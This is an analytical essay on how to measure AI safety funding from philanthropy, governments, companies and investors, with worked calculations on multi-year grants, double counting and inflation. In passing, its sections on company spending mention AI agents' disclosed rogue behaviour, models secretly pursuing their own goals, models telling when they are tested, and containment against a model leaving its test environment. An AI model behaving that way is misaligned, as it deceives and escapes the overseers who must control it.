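By September recipients had received little more than a quarter of the approved money. The tax filing lists about $41 million of grants in 2025. Approvals in 2026 were already 18 times that amount and payments about five times, so the foundation's measured growth depends heavily on whether a count uses approvals or payments. Growth in its assets is an even less useful measure, because although the foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, its predecessor already controlled OpenAI, and the October 2025 restructuring turned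 that control into shares with a price.

The OpenAI Foundation aimed to give $1 billion within a year, and it counts approved agreements towards that goal rather than cash paid out. By early December it had approved $1 billion over eight months but paid out only several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

Much of this money has nothing to do with AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 non-profits that share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. The relevant part is the AI resilience programme. Its grants total $130 million or more, and their recipients were still unpublished in November.

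Even if the list of recipients were published, the grants would need to be sorted by scope. The part the OpenAI Foundation calls "AI model safety", which covers independent testing, industry standards and basic research, best fits the narrow or middle scope. Until the recipients are public, it is safest to leave the $130 million out of the confirmed total and report it on a separate line.

### What donors could give

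Estimates based on assets are much larger. Nan Ransohoff estimated that donors hold roughly $370 billion of philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year across all causes. That is 10% to 27% of the assets each year, well above the roughly 5% that US law requires private foundations to distribute.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how much money might reach AI safety, strictly defined. The model starts with donors' assets and estimates how much they can turn into cash, how much of that cash they will give each year, and what share of their giving will go to safety. Its main result covers only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders.

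In the model's base case, the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic founders together supply $0.41 billion in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028, and the total barely changes from then until 2035. It jumps in 2028 because the model assumes both can turn much more of their stock into cash that year. The assumptions about giving matter as much as the size of the fortunes. The foundation's $221.5 billion yields $3.17 billion a year for safety, or 1.4% of its assets, while the founders' $78.3 billion yields $3.68 billion, or 4.7%.

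The model's $0.41 billion estimate for 2027 includes only new money, because it leaves out Coefficient and every other established funder. This is one reason it is lower than the more than $1 billion that Coefficient alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The other is that Coefficient's figure counts whole commitments, some of which will pay for work until 2029.

The omission matters more when PierreChuzeville calculates growth. The 2028 figure is 16.7 times the 2027 figure, but that ratio covers only two donors. If established funders gave a steady $1 billion a year, the total would rise from $1.41 billion to $7.84 billion, a factor of 5.6. PierreChuzeville also calculates a 31-fold increase by comparing the 2028 figure with a 2025 baseline of $220 million for the whole field. That baseline is lower than the $351 million that Coefficient says it committed in 2025, though a stricter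 scope may explain part of the gap.

PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast. Its base case requires the OpenAI Foundation to give AI safety about 24 times the $130 million for all of AI resilience, every year. The foundation has enough money to do this but has not committed it.

### Spreading multi-year grants

A multi-year grant belongs in the years when the recipient spends it. If the recipient's own budget isn't available, the usual approximation is to divide the grant evenly:

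yearly spending = commitment / number of years

In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The grants add about $138 million to 2026 commitments, but only about $58 million a year to spending while both are running ($35 million for Redwood and $22.7 million for Epoch).

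Calendar years complicate this slightly, because few grants start on 1 January. The table shows spending in millions of dollars, assuming that both grants start in mid-2026 and that the recipients spend at a steady rate.

| Grant | Committed in 2026 | Spent in 2026 | Spent in 2027 | Spent in 2028 | Spent in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 70 | 17.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | 68 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
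| Both | 138 | 28.8 | 57.7 | 40.2 | 11.3 |

On these assumptions, only about a fifth of the money pays for work in 2026. The fall after 2027 may not happen, since Coefficient could renew both grants before they run out.

The Epoch grant is a renewal, so some of it replaces older support. According to Coefficient Giving, the $68 million is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years. The earlier support therefore came to less than $34 million, or less than $8.5 million a year. The new grant covers three years, so Coefficient's yearly support for Epoch rises by at least $14 million, or at least 2.7-fold.

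Dividing a grant equally between years gives a poor estimate of yearly spending when an organisation is expanding quickly. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. If its spending from the grant rose in the ratio 1:2:3, it would use $11.3 million in the first year, $22.7 million in the second and $34 million in the third. An equal split would put the first year at $22.7 million, twice as much.

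Sometimes the length of a grant is unknown. Coefficient Giving doesn't say how long its $160 million grant to the alignment organisation Resolution will last. Spread over two years, the grant would come to $80 million a year, and over five years, $32 million. The $48 million difference is almost as large as the Redwood and Epoch grants combined, so a single missing term can noticeably change the field's total. When the term is unknown, a yearly estimate should show the result for both a short term and a long one.

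Spreading grants over the years in which they are spent also changes growth rates. Growth in commitments overstates growth in spending while commitments are accelerating and understates it once they level off. Suppose recipients spend half of every commitment in the year they receive it and half in the next. Coefficient's commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and a projected $1 billion in 2026 would then support spending of about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. Spending would grow by 160% in 2026, compared with 185% for commitments. If commitments then stayed at $1 billion in 2027, spending would still grow by 48% that year.

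In the field's early years, a single grant could distort the trend. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. That was almost three times the $10.5 million that *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* forecast the whole field would spend that year. Spreading the grant evenly over the three years removes the spike by counting $10 million in each. The grant was for general support, and OpenAI was building AI systems as well as studying their safety, so $10 million a year is an upper limit on what the grant added to safety work.

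The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, received an $11 million grant in 2021 that creates a similar distortion. The grant covered five years, so it averaged $2.2 million a year.

### The same dollars twice

In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made $6.67 million in grants that year across all its causes. Adding the two figures would give almost $9.8 million, but it would count the regranted money twice.

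The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count a dollar only when it reaches the organisation or person that will do the work, and to leave out grants between funders. Counting money when the original donor gives it also works, and records new money sooner. But a series has to follow one rule throughout, because a fund can hold money for a year or more before passing it on.

Grant money is also passing through more funders. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left, according to Manifund. About $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, the joint grant service, and the other $0.9 million was for the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Money from Coefficient could therefore pass through the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightcone Commons before reaching a researcher, and all three might count it in their totals.

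Programmes can also move between funders. In 2025, Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years. In September 2026, it handed BlueDot its grant programme for people changing careers, with money to run it. BlueDot's giving will grow, but much of that growth may be work that Coefficient used to fund directly.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund granted $2.77 million through Manifund's platform between January and November 2026, or 39% of the $7.05 million that passed through the platform in those months.

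The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the field's second-best-known grantmaker, has a different kind of overlap because it now shares a major donor with Coefficient. SFF organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, and until 2026 each round had a single main donor, Jaan Tallinn. In the main round of 2026, Tallinn provided $34.1 million and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also finances Coefficient, provided $29.0 million. Moskovitz's contribution was about as large as the 83% increase in SFF's yearly total, which was $33 million in 2023 and rose from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026.

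SFF recommended $34.3 million of grants in 2025, so Tallinn's giving through the fund hardly changed and Moskovitz accounts for nearly all of the increase. Moskovitz's $29.0 million should be subtracted from the field's total only if Coefficient's figure also includes it. If it doesn't, the money is a real addition, unless Moskovitz gave Coefficient that much less. Either way, the money is not evidence that a new donor has entered the field, which matters when judging how much AI safety depends on one fortune.

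SFF's total also needs adjusting for scope, because about 14% of the 2025 money went to biosecurity and other causes outside AI. Its figures are recommendations, which can change. The 2026 total fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after SFF published it, and SFF publicly withdrew one recommendation.

Lightcone Commons draws on several of the same donors. When it launched in July 2026, its tentative list of funders included Tallinn with $10 million, Moskovitz with about $5 million and the Long-Term Future Fund with about $2 million. Two anonymous donors, a smaller fund and two individuals brought the total to about $24 million. By November, Lightcone Commons expected its first round to grant about $45 million, but it had published no results and no longer listed amounts for most of its funders.

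The clearest amount to subtract from that $45 million when totaling the field's giving is the Long-Term Future Fund's $2 million, which may already be counted under the fund's own name. An estimate of giving by new donors would leave out at least $17 million, because Tallinn and Moskovitz were giving to AI safety long before Lightcone Commons existed.

A single investment can fall under two causes. Manifund reports that Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The money a company receives counts as AI safety funding if its work is within scope, while the donated shares count as global health funding. Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so a database that lists only the malaria charity as the recipient could miss a good deal of safety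 funding.

### Money that never arrived

Some grant commitments fall through. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and had committed an estimated $32 million to AI safety by August. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the donations they received after 11 August, and some earlier grants may never have been paid in full.

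The 2023 overview of AI safety funding counted the Future Fund's grants only up to August 2022, and warned that the result could still be too high. This is a reasonable compromise, but it shouldn't be the only total reported, because the choice of which grants to count can reverse the trend. Suppose all other funders gave $80 million in 2022 and $100 million in 2023. Giving grew by 25% if the Future Fund is left out, but fell by 11% if its full $32 million is included in the 2022 total.

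The right figure for spending is between zero and $32 million. A recipient that hired people in the summer of 2022 and later returned part of its grant still spent some of the money on AI safety, and perhaps replaced what it returned with its reserves or money from another funder. If another funder replaced the lost grant, counting both grants would count the same work twice.

Announced money more often arrives late than fails to arrive. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The fund distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025. Anyone who enters the full amount under 2023 records growth at least a year early.

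### Checking against recipients' accounts

Recipients' figures are a useful check on funders' figures because both cover the same money. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, announced in January 2026 that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund.

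A researcher can add up these funders' published 2025 grants to FAR.AI and compare the total with $30 million. A large shortfall would suggest that some grants are missing from the databases, while a much higher total would point to double counting or misdated grants. The comparison is approximate because "over $30 million" is a round number and smaller supporters may have contributed.

The list of supporters also shows where regranting may lead to double counting. CSET has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, so a count may already include some of the money it gave FAR.AI. The AI Safety Fund gets money from AI companies, so its grants could be counted once as philanthropy and again in an estimate of what companies spend on safety.

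The announcement doesn't break down the $30 million by funder or year. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to at least 30 within a year, start a governance team, and run more workshops and fellowships. Spending the whole sum in one year would come to about $1 million per researcher, which seems too much for a non-profit of that size. FAR.AI's stated goals run to 2028. If the money lasts three years, it adds about $10 million a year.

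Accounts can replace that guess once they are available. The line to use on a US tax return is total expenses, because non-profits generally record an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in the year they receive the promise. The revenue line therefore has the same spike as a list of commitments. If only payments and reserves are known, spending follows from them:

expenditure = money received + opening reserves − closing reserves

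A group that receives $12 million in a year while its reserves rise from $5 million to $9 million has spent $8 million. This calculation covers all its income, so a researcher must still subtract spending on work outside the chosen scope and any grants the group passed on to others.

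## Government budgets and company safety teams

The rest of AI safety funding comes from governments and AI companies. Governments publish their budgets, though often as a single total for several years. Companies publish almost nothing about their safety spending, so outsiders have to estimate it from the number of researchers each company employs.

### What governments have promised

The UK AI Security Institute has the best-documented budget. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists £240 million for it over the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, an average of £60 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the same £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and WiredGov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) lists that £2 billion for the same four years. These three figures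 overlap, so entering more than one would count the same money twice.

The institute's £60 million a year is about 20% more than its earlier budget, which a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, published in July 2026, puts at about £50 million a year. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. Comparing that sum with £240 million gives growth of 140%, which overstates the increase in annual funding.

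Dividing a multi-year budget equally across its years can overstate a new institute's early funding, as it can with a grant to an expanding organisation. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, but AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that it was getting only A$3.5 million in the current financial year.

The table converts the amounts in the main announcements to US dollars at the dataset's exchange rates ($1.25 to the pound, $1.08 to the euro, $0.73 to the Canadian dollar and $0.66 to the Australian dollar). The Canadian, EU, ARIA and NIST amounts also come from the dataset.

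| Body or programme | Announced sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | $75 million |
| Safeguarded AI, at the UK research agency ARIA | £59 million | Whole programme | Depends on its length |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years | $7.3 million |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Four years | $4.9 million |
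| EU AI Office | €9.08 million | One entry, for evaluation work | Depends on its length |
| US institute at NIST, now CAISI | $10 million | 2024 | $10 million |
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | 2023 and 2024 | $10 million |

The entry for the US institute is the weakest. It has no data after 2024, though the institute kept testing models under its new names. Searching for its acronym, CAISI, can also return results for the Canadian institute, which uses the same one.

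The National Science Foundation (NSF) now also runs AI Forge with the defence research agency DARPA to fund university work on interpretability, control and robustness. Manifund reports that AI Forge's next awards will be about $1.5 million each over one year, but not how many there will be, so the programme can't yet be included in a funding total.

Exchange rates can also create apparent growth. If the pound rose from $1.25 to $1.35, the UK institute's £60 million would go from $75 million to $81 million, an 8% increase with no change in pounds. Growth should be calculated in the local currency, and totals for several countries should use one fixed set of rates. Sources' dollar figures may also not be in US dollars. AAP puts the UK institute's annual budget at $120 million. That would be £96 million if the figure were in US dollars, far above the official average, but about £63 million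 if it were in Australian dollars, so AAP almost certainly means Australian dollars.

### From budget to outturn

A budget is permission to spend, and what a department actually spends, called its outturn, can differ from it a good deal. The UK institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024-25, or around 5% of its budget, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025). If the institute underspent by the same proportion, it would spend £57 million of its £60 million budget, but there is no reason to think that underspending is spread evenly across a department.

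The institute's actual spending is hard to isolate because the institute is a directorate inside government without its own accounts. DSIT's supplementary estimate for 2025-26, published by UK Parliament, assigns extra money to headings as broad as "Science and Research". A parliamentary question or a freedom of information request would be a more direct way to get the figure.

Staff numbers provide a rough check on the budget. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the institute at roughly 100 employees, while DSIT (2026) reports over 100 technical staff. A budget of £50 million to £60 million would come to about £500,000 to £600,000 per person. That is far above civil service salaries, so either much of the money goes on computing, contracts and grants, or the institute isn't spending its full budget, and the headcount alone can't distinguish between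 these explanations.

Actual spending will soon be harder to track because the institute is leaving DSIT. Computer Weekly reports that UKRI, Britain's main research funder, is also leaving DSIT for a new business department. The £240 million was part of DSIT's settlement, but the spending will appear in other accounts.

### Wider mandates and shared funds

Some of the largest government figures for "AI safety" are the budgets of bodies that mostly do other work. ARIA funds high-risk research in many fields. It had £800 million for its first five years, and Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* reports the later increase. Its safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million. Counting ARIA's original budget instead of the programme's would overstate its safety funding almost fourteenfold.

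Ministers sometimes encourage people to count general AI funding as safety funding. When a peer asked what the government was doing for start-ups in AI safety and governance, the minister cited up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit (Parallel Parliament, *New Businesses*, 2026), which supports promising British AI companies of all kinds. That sum is more than twice the institute's four-year allocation. A safety total should include only the unit's investments in companies whose work is within scope.

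The EU AI Office needs similar care because it also enforces the EU's AI law. Its evaluations of dangerous capabilities fall within even a narrow scope, but its ordinary compliance work may fall outside all three.

Governments also pass on some of their safety funding as grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme at the UK institute, with grants of up to £200,000 per project. If the total already includes the institute's budget, adding these grants from a university's accounts would count the same money twice.

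The institute's Alignment Project is harder to classify because it has several funders. A minister called it a consortium distributing up to £27 million, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other backers include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but nobody has published how much each one gave. A tally could therefore split the £27 million among government, philanthropy and companies, or count the full amount under all three. The safest approach is to list the project separately and exclude it from those categories.

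The NSF scheme has the same problem on a smaller scale, but the government's share is known to be $15 million, because Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the scheme's $20 million.

### Computing time as a gift

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a donation of compute to British researchers "valued at $250 million" over five years, or $50 million a year. That is two-thirds of the UK institute's average annual budget, so a funding total can change substantially depending on how the donation is counted.

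Nvidia will pay for researchers' access to computers run by its cloud partners in Britain rather than give them cash. In October it had yet to choose the providers or agree commercial terms, and it has not explained how it arrived at $250 million. Some invented prices show how much the valuation method could change the figure. If the $50 million a year represents 12.5 million hours of chip time at a list price of $4 an hour, and a large customer could rent the same chips for $2.50, the market value is about $31 million. If researchers spending their own money would have bought only a quarter of those hours, the gift replaces less than $8 million of their spending. All three valuations are defensible, but only the market value is comparable with a cash grant spent on computing.

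The cost to Nvidia may be even lower, since its partners presumably buy their chips from Nvidia and some of the money could come back as sales. The computing would be just as useful to a researcher, so the donor's cost is a poor measure of the gift's value.

Nvidia says the compute will be dedicated to the safety and security of agents, AI systems that take actions on their own. But the named recipients have broader interests. BOLD, an Oxford-led laboratory, develops AI that learns and adapts alongside people. A laboratory led by University College London explores new open-source architectures, and Imperial College will work on robotics as well as safety engineering. Some of the research will use Nvidia's own security software. Most of the compute is for the wider British research community, and nobody can say how much of it fits Nvidia's stated scope until those projects are named.

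CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* accurately describes the computing as a pledge to Britain, but readers could mistake it for government funding. It belongs under companies, on a separate in-kind line, starting when researchers first get access. The amount is therefore zero for 2025 and probably very small for 2026. Manifund leaves it out of its table of funders.

Smaller gifts raise the same issue. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, has committed $5 million to safety research, but part of that covers the time of experts from its own platform, at a price Mercor sets.

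Governments also provide support in kind. The UK government, for example, has guaranteed the AI Security Institute dedicated access to public computing. The £2 billion AI plan that funds the institute also pays for a twentyfold expansion of the national research computing pool. If the institute uses that pool for free, the figure of £60 million a year understates its resources. If it pays for access from its own budget, adding the value of the compute would count the same money twice.

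### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

In the dataset of 323 events, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. This finding is based on 79 itemised grants worth $763.6 million, of which about $339 million came from governments, $415 million from philanthropists and the remaining $9 million from a company-backed fund. Philanthropists still gave more over the whole period, so the finding applies only to the most recent years.

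The itemised grants from all sources add up to about $335 million for 2024 to mid-2026, but Coefficient Giving alone says it committed $351 million in 2025. The list therefore can't be used to rank Coefficient Giving against governments.

Much of the gap arises because the dataset counts government and philanthropic money differently. It counts several government programmes at their full announced budgets, including the British taskforce's £100 million and Canada's C$50 million over five years. For philanthropists, it counts individual grants and leaves out the donors' yearly totals. This avoids double counting within philanthropy, but it means comparing a government's five-year plan with only the grants the compiler recorded. The compiler missed many grants. Coefficient's main AI fund lists 189 for 2025, more than twice the number in the entire dataset.

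Governments took the lead only after a late search for missing institutes added many of their entries. The compiler warns that the number of events reflects how much was recorded, and the same caution applies to the amounts of money.

The government total is slightly inflated. The dataset lists the UK institute at about $159 million. At the dataset's exchange rate, the £100 million taskforce and the £27 million Alignment Project add up to $158.75 million, so the figure appears to count the whole Alignment Project, including private contributions. The compiler flags this overlap.

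Governments probably made larger new commitments than philanthropic funders in 2023. The British government announced £100 million, or $125 million, and the NSF scheme added $10 million. The 2023 overview of AI safety funding lists about $46 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, a total of about $80 million.

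Governments actually spent well short of $80 million in 2023. The British taskforce existed for only about eight months of that year. At a steady £50 million a year it would have spent about $42 million, and a new organisation is unlikely to have reached that rate immediately. Adding the NSF's $10 million would bring the total to about $52 million.

For 2025, a rough government figure can be built from these parts:

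- $62.5 million for the UK institute, at £50 million a year
- $15 million to $25 million for ARIA's programme, if it lasts between three and five years
- $7.3 million for Canada and at most $2.3 million for Australia
- $10 million for the US institute, if its budget stayed at the 2024 level
- $3 million to $10 million for the EU AI Office, if its entry covers between one and three years

The listed government programmes total between $100 million and $117 million. Coefficient's commitments would have supported about $260 million of spending in 2025 if recipients spread each award over two years. The government figure is incomplete, since the dataset lists institutes in Germany, India and Singapore without amounts. But the missing programmes would have to be larger than all the listed ones together for the government total to match Coefficient's.

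The finding that governments became substantial funders in 2023 looks sound. They had paid for almost nothing on the list before then. The claim that they overtook philanthropy is true of one year's announcements but very unlikely to be true of spending in 2025.

### Estimating what companies spend

There is only one workable public method for company spending:

company spending = safety staff (FTE) × average salary × overhead multiplier

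The multiplier covers payroll taxes, benefits, offices, travel and computing. The 2023 overview estimated it from the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the work is theoretical, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on models. The overview used a multiplier of about two.

Its inputs for four companies were as follows. The last column multiplies the middle of each team range by the cost per person.

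| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5 to 20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $5.0 million |
| OpenAI | 5 to 20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $7.5 million |
| Anthropic | 10 to 40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $15.0 million |
| Conjecture | 5 to 15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $3.0 million |
| Total | 25 to 95 | | | $30.5 million |

The overview's model, which uses ranges rather than midpoints, gave an estimate of $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding up the lowest figures for each company, and separately the highest, would give a much wider range, from about $12 million to $73 million. The model's range is narrower because all four teams are unlikely to be at their smallest, or their largest, at the same time.

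That reasoning works for team sizes, where an error in the estimate for DeepMind is mostly unrelated to any error in the estimate for Anthropic. It works less well for the multiplier, because an error there shifts every company's figure in the same direction. With the midpoint team sizes and the table's salaries, a multiplier of 1.6 gives $27 million and one of 3.3 gives $55 million. Treating the companies like Redwood is enough to raise the central estimate above the top of the published range. The true uncertainty was therefore wider than $19 million to $54 million, even in 2023.

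By 2026 none of the inputs was reliable enough to reuse. The team sizes date from when the companies were a fraction of their present size, and the list of companies predates the alignment and safety team for superintelligence that Meta set up in 2025. The salaries are also too low. In November 2026 the small non-profit behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund was advertising engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, well above the overview's figure for DeepMind.

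The multiplier has probably aged worst. It comes from non-profits that had to raise money for every hour of computing, while a safety team inside a large AI company can test the company's biggest models on the company's own machines. The overview already suspected that its total was too low for this reason. It is better to estimate computing separately:

company spending = FTE × salary × staff overhead + compute

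Suppose 100 researchers earn $500,000 a year each and overhead adds 50% to their salaries. Employing them costs $75 million a year. If each also uses $1 million of computing a year, the total is $175 million, and more than half of it depends on computing spending per researcher, which companies don't publish.

For 2025 and 2026, we can estimate the cost per 100 FTE. At the overview's rate for OpenAI and Anthropic, 100 FTE cost $60 million a year. Keeping the $360,000 salary but using Redwood's multiplier gives $119 million, and also raising the salary to $600,000 gives $198 million. These are scenarios, and the highest may still be too low for a team that trains large models. They can be scaled to any staff count, but they are far too imprecise for calculating growth from 2025 to 2026.

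A comparison with 2023 needs a matched sample of companies and the same treatment of computing at both dates.

### What companies disclose and what they promise

Companies publish a lot about safety but not how much they spend on it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. Developers also publish the results of tests on new models. These documents describe procedures, but readers can't infer staffing from them because the number of people a procedure takes can vary widely.

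It has also become harder to tell where a safety team ends. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an interpretability method in its audit to check whether the model could tell it was being tested. The people who develop such a method clearly do safety work. The engineers who run it for every release may belong to a product team, where a count based on team names would miss them.

Grants to outsiders are the most visible company spending on safety. OpenAI announced $10 million of grants for safety research in December 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which large AI companies back, awarded $4 million in November 2024 and more than $5.2 million in December 2025. Manifund thinks the fund is now winding down. Its closure would make company giving appear to fall, regardless of how much the companies spent on safety internally.

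Promises about internal resources are harder to use as a measure of growth. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would give its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had already secured, spread over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.

The promise covered 20% of a fixed stock of compute, although it is often shortened to "20% of OpenAI's compute". Its share of the total would therefore have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips. The team also lasted only ten of the planned 48 months. Even if it had used its allocation at a steady rate, it would have used only about a fifth of the allocation, or roughly 4% of the original stock. Counting the full promise as safety spending would overstate the amount about fivefold in that case, and the true amount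 could be much lower.

Entering zero for OpenAI after May 2024 would also be wrong, because its safety work continued. In December 2024, OpenAI published a new method for training models to follow safety rules. In September 2025, it and the evaluation group Apollo Research published a training method meant to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals. Closing a named team is evidence that a company's priorities have changed, but the work can continue elsewhere in the company.

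Security work raises the opposite problem, because it can make a company's safety staff appear to grow suddenly. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by AI agents. If a company responds by moving engineers into security, they may be doing work that a narrow count is meant to include, or they may be protecting the company from ordinary hackers.

A job's purpose is a better guide than its department to whether it counts as safety work. An engineer who builds barriers to stop a model from leaving its test environment counts under the narrow scope. So does one who protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, if the aim is to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it. Routine work on staff passwords or customer accounts doesn't count. If a company moved people into in-scope work during 2026, only the months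 after the move count toward that year's FTE. A transfer from alignment research to containment adds nothing to the total because both are in scope.

The company figures also need to cover the same categories of work as the philanthropic ones. Coefficient's yearly totals include security, so comparing them with a company estimate that excludes it would make philanthropy look relatively larger than it is. The easiest fix is to calculate the company estimate twice, with and without security staff.

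### Why venture capital needs its own line

Investors have put about $268 million into five start-ups that the dataset classes as AI safety firms.

| Company | Investment |
|---|---|
| Protect AI | $108.5 million |
| Goodfire | $50 million |
| HiddenLayer | $50 million |
| Gray Swan | $40 million |
| Lakera | $20 million |

Investment in safety start-ups should be counted separately from grants, although both can pay for researchers. An investor buys part of a company and expects a return, and the company may spend the money on sales staff or keep it for years. A start-up also has income from customers, so its spending on safety could exceed what investors put in.

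The money is also hard to classify by scope. Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which together raised two-thirds of it, sell products that protect businesses' AI systems from attack. This is robustness work in the broad sense, but much of it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Goodfire, which works on interpretability, fits the narrow and middle scopes better. The $50 million it raised is almost fifty times the $1.04 million of interpretability grants in the dataset. Real investor interest explains part of that difference, but the dataset's thin coverage of grants must also contribute.

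Takeovers can distort funding totals even more. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, bought Protect AI for $634.5 million. That money went to Protect AI's shareholders for an existing business, so none of it was spending on safety research. An automated search for "AI safety funding" could easily include it, and it would exceed all the government funding in the dataset.

Anthropic, the extreme case, has always presented itself as a company concerned with safety, and by January 2025 it had raised more than $7 billion. Most of that paid for building and selling AI models. If all of it counted as safety funding, it would dwarf funding from philanthropy and government, which is why the 2023 overview counted only the cost of Anthropic's safety team. It likewise counted a few million dollars a year for Conjecture rather than the $25 million the company had raised.

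The same rule works for newer start-ups. Their safety researchers can go into the company estimate at a set amount per FTE, while investment goes on a separate line that is left out of the total. The lines need to be separate from the start. For example, Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations, reports that its organisations and companies have raised $500 million in follow-on funding. Its portfolio includes both non-profits and businesses, so the figure may well mix grants with equity, and without a breakdown it can't go on either line.

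## Adjusting for inflation, salaries and computing costs

The figures for philanthropy, governments and companies are not adjusted for inflation. A dollar covered slightly less rent in 2025 than in 2024 and probably bought less of an AI researcher's time. Whether it bought more or less computing depends on what the computing was for.

Coefficient Giving's commitments show how the choice of deflator affects estimates of real growth. They rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, a factor of 2.09, or 109% growth before any adjustment. If prices in general rose 3%, the real factor is 2.09 / 1.03, or 2.03, which is 103% growth. If the cost of employing a researcher rose 20%, the real factor is 1.74, which is 74% growth. The 3% and 20% increases are illustrative.

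### What each price index is for

The US Consumer Price Index (CPI) is suitable for measuring what donors gave up, because it tracks the prices of things they could have bought instead, such as housing, meals and travel. Shelter makes up 35% of the index, food 13% and energy 8%. A safety organisation buys little of this directly, but its staff do, and they will eventually ask for pay that keeps up with these prices.

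Prices rose 2.7% over the 12 months to December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), and the bureau reported that the 12-month rate had reached 4.2% by May 2026. Petrol prices rose 37.4% over the year to October 2026, enough on their own to add more than one percentage point to the index. The cost of a researcher or a data-centre contract needn't follow the price of petrol, so consumer prices may be a poor guide to how the cost of safety work changed in 2026.

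The series also has no figure for October 2025, because a lapse in federal funding stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices that month. The bureau therefore can't publish a 12-month rate for October 2026, but its monthly figures compound to 2.2% between March and October 2026, equivalent to about 3.8% a year.

Official research statistics conventionally use the GDP deflator, which covers everything a country produces. The OECD's Frascati Manual, the international handbook on research statistics, and the US National Science Foundation both follow this convention. White House budget guidance typically refers to the same index, according to the National Institutes of Health page *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index*. Using the deflator makes AI safety spending comparable with published figures for other kinds of research. But it includes exports, such as American oil,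 and leaves out imports, such as most AI chips.

Dividing nominal GDP growth by real GDP growth gives the growth of the GDP deflator. In the second quarter of 2026, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in current dollars and 1.5% in real terms (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026), so the deflator rose at an annual rate of 1.080 / 1.015 − 1, or 6.4%. That is how much it would rise over a full year if the quarter's pace continued. It rose only about 1.6% within the quarter, so using 6.4% as the inflation rate for 2026 would be a mistake.

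The price index for gross domestic purchases, which is closely related to the deflator, covers what Americans buy, including imports. It rose 2.6% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026).

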